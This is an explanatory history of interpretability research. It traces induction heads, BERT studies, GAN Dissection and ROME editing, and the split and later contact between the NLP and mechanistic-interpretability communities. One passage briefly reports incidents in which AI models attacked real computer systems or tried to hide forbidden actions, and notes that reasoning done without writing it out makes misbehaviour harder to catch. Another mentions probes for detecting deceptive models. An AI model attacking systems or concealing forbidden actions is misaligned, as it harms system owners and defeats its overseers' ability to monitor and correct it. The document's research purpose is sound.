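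The researchers had no such experiments for the large models, and they had saved only about 15 snapshots of each during training, so two events could easily seem to coincide. They also point out that models might be learning to combine heads in general at this stage, with induction heads only one of several results. There is good evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning in the smallest models. For large models, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that they contribute to it.

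Some heads in the largest model did more than copy text literally. One attended from words in a French or German sentence to the word that should come next in the English version. Another handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. At the colon, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also repeated random sequences, so they met the strict definition of an induction head. The researchers suggest that such heads match similar meanings rather than identical tokens, but they could not trace how this works in a model with feed-forward blocks.

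### Beyond a catalogue of single heads

The NLP studies of BERT had scored heads individually, by what they attend to or by the effect of removing them. A researcher using those methods could find both parts of an induction circuit and still misunderstand it. The previous-token head would have a diagonal attention pattern, which Kovaleva and colleagues counted among those unlikely to reflect grammar beyond adjacent words. The researcher might conclude that this head only provides local context, when its output determines where another head attends several hundred tokens later.

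The induction head's attention pattern is easier to interpret because it shows which earlier token the head predicts will recur, but it does not show how the head found that token. Elhage and colleagues use this example to explain that a head's attention map is a good guide to its contribution when the head works alone, but a much poorer one when other heads have shaped its queries, keys or values.

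The analysis of weights also gave later researchers a component to look for in larger circuits, the induction head. In the circuit Wang and colleagues traced, induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, but they help detect the repeated name instead of predicting the next word. A label for what a head does on one kind of text may therefore not describe its role in another.

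This advance had limitations. Clark and colleagues could score every head in BERT on ordinary newspaper text, but the full account of an induction head came from a model too small to write good sentences. Elhage and colleagues had also made little progress on feed-forward blocks, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### Debts the 2021 paper acknowledges

Elhage and colleagues write that their work "follows the lead of several previous papers" on attention heads in transformers, and that it benefited from them. They see the largest difference as "a matter of goals", since they wanted to explain the whole computation from input to output while the earlier papers mostly described attention patterns. For the rest of BERTology, they refer readers to a "fantastic" review by Rogers and colleagues. They also explain why they did not use probes, which start from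 a property the researcher chooses instead of the model's own mechanism.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" named "skip-trigrams", patterns such as "keep … in mind", after word2vec's skip-gram method. It describes the logit lens as an earlier use of the residual stream's linear structure, and says that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same expansion into paths for a different purpose. It claims novelty only for using the mathematics to reverse engineer models.

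"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" states that the circuits approach, developed on image models, "needs to be significantly rethought in the context of language models". Attention heads have no close equivalent in image networks, and comparing neurons in adjacent layers does not apply to the residual stream, which every layer can read.

By the definitions used earlier, this counts as borrowing from both fields. The word "circuit" and the aim of explaining a computation from its weights came from the image research. The idea that heads have individual roles worth studying came from NLP. The split into QK and OV circuits and the account of composition came mostly from work on the transformer itself, so it would be misleading to credit either field with them.

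### From image generators to edited facts

A second line of vision research influenced language models more directly. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into realistic images. Its first author, David Bau, is not the Bau who led the study of translation neurons that year.

The activations at any layer of the generator determine the final image, so they must contain information about every object in it. Bau and colleagues therefore asked how the network encodes an object rather than whether it does. Pimentel and colleagues made much the same point about BERT two years later.

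The researchers first looked for units whose activity overlapped with a type of object. In a network trained on dining rooms, 31 of the 512 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables. But a unit that is active wherever there is a tree need not be what makes the tree appear. To find out, they forced sets of units off by setting them to zero, and on by setting them to a fixed value for that type of object. They measured

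average causal effect = share of tree pixels with the units on − share of tree pixels with the units off

and divided it by how common trees normally are, so that they could compare rare and common objects. If trees cover 50% of the tested area with the units on, 10% with them off and 20% normally, the effect is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 2.

Most objects depended on several units, and there were too many possible sets of units to try them all. The researchers instead gave each unit a coefficient between 0 and 1 that set how strongly to intervene on it, and trained the coefficients to maximise the effect while keeping them small. Switching off more and more of the highest-ranked units gradually removed the trees from pictures of churches but left the buildings. Switching them on at a chosen place added trees that fitted the surroundings.

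These experiments came more than a year before Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis, and both studies rely on Judea Pearl's work on causality. But Bau and colleagues set units to fixed values instead of values from a second input. The closer NLP parallel is the translation study of the same year, whose researchers also set neurons to fixed values.

In 2020 David Bau and another group of colleagues changed the generator's weights instead of its activations. They could, for example, change the rule for drawing towers so that trees grew from the tops. They treated a layer as a memory in which a matrix W turns each "key" k, a pattern in its input, into a "value" Wk. To make one key k\* produce a new value v\* while changing the other values as little as possible, one can use

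new W = W + (v\* − W k\*) uᵀ / (uᵀ k\*), with u = C⁻¹ k\*

where C is the sum of k kᵀ over keys from ordinary inputs. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the value changes in proportion to uᵀk, so a key for which this product is zero is unaffected. The factor C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that ordinary keys often use.

ROME applied this idea to facts in GPT, combining an editing method from vision with a localisation method from NLP. Its keys are the neuron activations that a subject such as "The Space Needle" produces in a feed-forward block, and the new value makes the model predict a different city. David Bau worked on both ROME and the earlier vision project, and the ROME paper credits the earlier method.

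### The aim of full reverse engineering

In a 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues compared their project to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read. They hoped this would help explain safety problems in language models and perhaps predict new ones. They expected to understand only a small part of large models without progress on feed-forward blocks. In a February 2023 update, Olah still called those blocks the paper's biggest weakness and pointed to research on superposition as the main response.

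Two of the leading teams have since given up full reverse engineering as their main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear more directly on the safety of advanced AI. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had previously tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

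Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at solving problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. An investigator may need to know what information influenced one decision, which is a much smaller question than how the whole network works.

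Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, reached the opposite conclusion in October 2026, two months before Anthropic's announcement, arguing that the outlook for reading networks directly may be far better than researchers had feared. Cammarata proposed returning to neurons and circuits, with AI agents running the experiments. This would remove much of the human labour that slowed the early studies, in which Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours examining the neurons of image models.

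## Why did two research communities form, and how do they describe the field's origins?

The researchers who studied BERT and those who studied circuits had different backgrounds, met at different events and published in different places. Even after both groups were working on transformers, many researchers in each knew little about the other. Members of both have since written histories of the field that disagree about where it began.

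### Separate venues

The NLP community was the first of the two to set up venues for interpretability work. Many NLP researchers had struggled to find an audience for it until 2018, when the first BlackboxNLP workshop became one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional society in NLP. In 2020 the ACL's main conference added a track for "interpretability and analysis". In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues counted 90 papers on the subject in 2020 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, and 160 in 2023.

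Machine learning researchers outside NLP paid little attention to these conferences. At the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), more than three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any ACL conference, according to an analysis that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite. In vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which show how much each pixel affects a prediction. The simplest version gives pixel x the score

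saliency(x) = | ∂s / ∂x |

where s is the network's score for a category such as "dog". Such a map shows which pixels matter but not what the layers in between compute, and researchers were starting to doubt that the maps were reliable.

Chris Olah has confirmed more than once that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the circuits work from saliency maps. The term came out of the series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021, beginning with *Zoom In*. Olah was therefore contrasting the circuits work with a computer vision method, not with probing or other NLP research.

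After Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, a community formed around its work. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe many members as new to NLP and some as new to machine learning. Many joined because they believed language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people concerned with AI safety argued against publishing interpretability research because it might speed up the development of dangerous systems.

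An NLP researcher who followed only conferences and journals would have missed most of this work. The newcomers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Several popular introductory guides made the problem worse by starting their reading on language models with work from 2021 or 2022. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda avoided a strict definition of mechanistic interpretability and wrote that it "feels distinct" from other interpretability research, partly because of its culture and "research taste".

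### Complaints and contact

In 2023 the newcomers began to publish more at academic conferences, and NLP researchers complained on social media about missing references. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others important but objected that it ignored about five years of research on the same topics. Jacob Andreas joked that "it's that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi pointed out that a 2014 paper already contained an example similar to a new finding.

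The complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote are about probing, word meaning and the geometry of representations, or about missing citations in general. None is about induction heads or reading algorithms from weights. The complaints are good evidence that newcomers repeated some NLP work, but not that all of the newcomers' work was repetition.

Belinkov also invited the newcomers to submit to NLP venues, and BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023. Nanda conceded there that his community had tried to publish at machine learning conferences but not at specialised NLP venues. An ACL policy on preprints had been one deterrent, but it no longer applied by 2024.

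ICML hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. Its organisers included Nanda as well as Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, who had published in NLP on feed-forward layers and interchange interventions. That November, Saphra and Wiegreffe presented their history of the two communities at BlackboxNLP. In 2025 the exchange went in both directions. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* includes a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, and ICML lists Belinkov, Geiger and Wiegreffe among the 23 presenters of *MIB*, whose full title includes "mechanistic interpretability".

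Saphra and Wiegreffe also suggest a practical reason why NLP researchers adopted the name. Students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability, and charities concerned about AI risk had given millions of dollars in grants for it, so a researcher could benefit from the label without changing methods.

### Did NLP follow vision?

According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, mechanistic interpretability began with image models, and an NLP interpretability community, mostly unaware of the mechanistic research, then "unfolded" as language models attracted attention.

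The dates contradict the second half of this account. NLP researchers published probing papers in 2015 and held their first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, while *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020. Starting with the 2014 images of AlexNet's filters would put vision a year ahead of probing, but a history that begins before the term "mechanistic interpretability" should also include earlier work on language. Barez and colleagues point to a 1991 study in which Elman traced how a small recurrent network's hidden state changed as it read a sentence word by word. *Unboxing the Black Box* itself notes that probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability.

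It also states that both communities shared the goal of AI safety, and cites Saphra and Wiegreffe. But in their account, many of the newcomers worried about catastrophic risks from AI, while the motives common to both groups were curiosity, social responsibility and the wish to improve their tools.

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that a movement with distinct technical aims in computer vision later entered NLP "without engaging the existing community". This account fits the dates and the separate venues, but it fits the citations less well. The 2021 paper on transformer circuits discussed and credited earlier work on attention heads, so the newcomers knew at least some of the NLP literature, even if they rarely took part in NLP conferences.

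Saphra and Wiegreffe also argue that culture, not methods, set the newcomers apart within NLP. The evidence in earlier sections mostly supports them on probes, steering and the study of single neurons. It doesn't support them on the early transformer work, which multiplied weight matrices to show how two heads combine, because the BERT studies had nothing like this. Saphra and Wiegreffe partly acknowledge the difference when they write that induction heads went beyond earlier descriptions of individual heads.

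They had both worked on NLP interpretability before 2020, although they also discussed their paper with Olah and Nanda. They assign a paper to a community by how its lead authors entered the field, regardless of its method. This is sensible for a history of a community, but it cannot show where an idea came from, because a member of one community can use a method invented in the other.

### A single causal history

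Mueller and colleagues organise the field around a type of evidence rather than a community. Their history begins with the small networks of the 1980s, whose weights a person could read directly. In the 1990s researchers wrote programs to extract rules or decision trees from networks, often after removing unneeded connections. As networks grew, the rule lists became too long to understand, and researchers turned to visualisation.

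In the 2010s, researchers began to share large pretrained models such as AlexNet and word2vec instead of building a new model for each study. Many people then wanted to know what the same few models had learned, and probing was a fast way to find out. But probing could not show which of that information a model used. Mueller and colleagues think this limitation probably encouraged the move to interventions, which they trace from 2017 to the mediation analysis of gender bias in 2020.

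This account explains well why methods changed when they did. The first papers on causal tracing and path patching also support its history of activation patching, because they credit the mediation study. But it omits the circuits work on image models, and it mentions the 2021 paper on transformer circuits only as a recent example of causal methods, though much of that paper's evidence came from analysing weights without any intervention.

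Mueller and colleagues call the overlap between causal and mechanistic interpretability "significant, but not total", and give sparse autoencoders as an example of a method based on correlation. Mediation analysis is therefore a useful common framework for comparing methods, but not all of them came from it.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, offer another explanation, based on changes in the models. They compare saliency maps to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied responses to stimuli and left mental processes aside. In their view, such methods suited networks trained for a single classification task, where people mainly wanted to know why the network gave a particular answer. Models trained on general text raised the question of what they had learned. This helps explain why NLP researchers, who had general-purpose word vectors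 by 2013, were studying internal representations while vision researchers still concentrated on saliency.

### Did the ideas come from neuroscience?

The most radical account comes from Lee Sharkey, who helped propose sparse autoencoders for language models in 2022. Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards of evidence from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thinking through artificial neural networks.

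Sharkey's examples include the ideas that a network represents things and that it can spread a representation over many neurons. The two fields also use similar methods. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel worked out the function of cells in the visual system by finding the images that made them fire, much as researchers now collect the texts that most activate an artificial neuron. Neuroscientists also disable parts of the brain by heating or cooling them, which resembles setting a model's components to zero. The fields have made similar discoveries too, such as a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in human brains in 2005 and a "Donald Trump neuron" in an artificial network in 2021.

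One reader with a background in neuroscience replied to the essay with two good objections. The first was that the older ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI were closely mixed, so it is hard to credit them to neuroscience in particular. The second was that scientists in nearly every field switch things off to see what happens. An ablation in a language model could therefore resemble one in a brain without being borrowed from neuroscience.

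The history in Sharkey's essay also weakens the claim that interpretability researchers inherited their ideas from neuroscience. Sharkey writes that polysemantic neurons caused a crisis that lasted until about 2022, and calls this a "curious deviation" from what neuroscientists already believed. Neuroscientists had described these neurons first, so researchers who had taken over their ideas should not have been surprised. This episode is better evidence that neuroscience came first than that interpretability researchers learned from it.

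The case for inheritance is strongest for sparse coding, because Bruno Olshausen worked on both the original vision studies and the later BERT study. It is weaker for mediation analysis, where researchers credit Judea Pearl's work on causality. The essay does not discuss mediation analysis, probing in NLP or BERTology.

Sharkey presents the whole argument as subjective and accepts that one could equally treat the field as part of machine learning. In a reply to a reader, Sharkey estimates that knowing more neuroscience might have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a huge amount.

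### What the newcomers brought

*Unboxing the Black Box* also reports that the newcomers answered their critics by arguing that detailed explanations of mechanisms gave deeper insight into a model's behaviour. The analysis of induction heads supports this argument, since it explained how two heads work together and not only what each attends to. The newcomers also had a different goal, to reverse-engineer whole networks.

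Saphra and Wiegreffe, who criticize the newcomers in other respects, credit them with much of the recent growth in interpretability research and with its new popularity. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the 2026 ICML workshop, that more than 600 people attended the previous one, at NeurIPS 2025.

The newcomers' share of the growth is harder to measure. Interpretability papers at ACL and EMNLP increased by 78% from 2020 to 2023, the fastest rate among the conference tracks that Mosbach and colleagues compared. For nearly all of that time, the newcomers published mostly on blogs and forums, so NLP interpretability grew without many papers from them.

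Searching for the name does not give a reliable count either. *Unboxing the Black Box* searched a large database of journals for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found only 23 publications for 2024. Such a search misses forum posts and every paper that uses the methods but not the name. Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" alone overcounts, because it also returns papers about mechanisms in fields such as biology.

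### What citations can show

The largest body of citation evidence comes from Mosbach and colleagues. They started with every ACL and EMNLP paper from 2018 to 2023, then added the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them, for a total of 185,384. They trained a classifier to assign the added papers to subfields. The classifier makes many mistakes, but in two separate checks it correctly identified whether a paper was about interpretability or analysis 78% and 88% of the time.

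A few famous papers can dominate an average, so Mosbach and colleagues used a measure that depends only on which of two papers has more citations:

citation success = P(a random paper from subfield A has more citations than a random paper from subfield B)

where both papers come from the same year. For interpretability against machine translation in 2023, the value was 57.1%, where 50% would mean no difference. Most citations of interpretability papers came from other subfields, so their readership was wider than a small circle of specialists.

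But a paper can cite interpretability research without being shaped by it. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to an automatic rating by the search engine Semantic Scholar. Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, most of whom did not work on interpretability. Respondents generally thought that NLP's progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than the others did.

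We can't tell from these data how much the circuits tradition took from NLP. The initial set of papers leaves out BlackboxNLP, the machine learning conferences, LessWrong and Anthropic's online articles, where much of the exchange would have taken place. The analysis also groups the two communities into a single interpretability subfield. And it ignores the context of citations, so a citation crediting an earlier method counts the same as one dismissing it.

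Even a complete citation record would not fully answer the question. Researchers can pick up an idea through a later paper, as the case of attention sinks showed, so a missing citation does not prove that they worked independently. An omission in a forum post is even weaker evidence, because no reviewer asks for missing references.

Researchers sometimes explain their own choices, as Olah has done for the word "mechanistic", and citation counts could not have revealed that reason. For most of the disputed methods, nobody has published a similar account of what the researchers had read, so we can only judge how likely it is that the methods were invented independently.

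### A term with four meanings

By 2024 "mechanistic" had become so ambiguous that Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguished four uses of it, two technical and two that depend on who did the work. The table applies them to research from earlier sections.

| Meaning of "mechanistic" | Probing BERT's layers, 2019 | Mediation analysis of GPT-2, 2020 | Anthropic's sparse autoencoders, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
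| Finds causal mechanisms inside a model | No | Yes | Only with added interventions |
| Describes a model's internals in any way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comes from the newcomers' community | No | No | Yes |
| Any interpretability research | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The workshops' descriptions of the subject show the change. In 2024 the organisers at ICML defined it as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms". In July 2025 the call for papers from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked for work that helps researchers use a network's internal states to understand it, and did not mention algorithms. In August the workshop's *Reminder* (2025) announced an "expanded scope" that covered "any work that furthers our ability to understand models".

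Probes fit this wider description. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites a paper by Agarwal, Navani and Barez from the 2025 workshop, on how well linear probes and steering generalise to new situations. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) also has a section on probes, although it cautions in a heading that they detect correlations, not causal variables. Even gradients, the basis of many saliency maps, are used again in attribution patching.

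Not everyone accepts the wider use of "mechanistic interpretability". A 2026 forum post, *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, explains to newcomers that the term once meant reverse engineering, which people now call "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. One commenter asked whether anyone really applied the term to linear probes, which they said would be "perverse". Another answered yes and linked to the posters from the ICML 2026 workshop. Davies and Khakzar had already proposed to avoid the problem by using two names, "semantic interpretation" for studies of what a model represents and "algorithmic interpretation" for studies of what it computes.

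The post warns that the change can mislead readers of older AI safety texts. Someone who predicted in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability would expose a deceptive model may have assumed that researchers could reverse-engineer the model's algorithms. A probe that detects deception in 2026 would count as mechanistic interpretability under the current meaning, but it would not fulfil that prediction.

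The field also appears to start earlier if "mechanistic interpretability" covers any study of a model's internals. By that definition, NLP researchers were doing it by 2015, five years before it had a name. Barez and colleagues, whose 2026 survey has contributors from both communities, go back further and include researchers who extracted simple state machines from recurrent networks in 1992. They say this work resembles the later search for circuits, but don't claim that circuits researchers learned from it.
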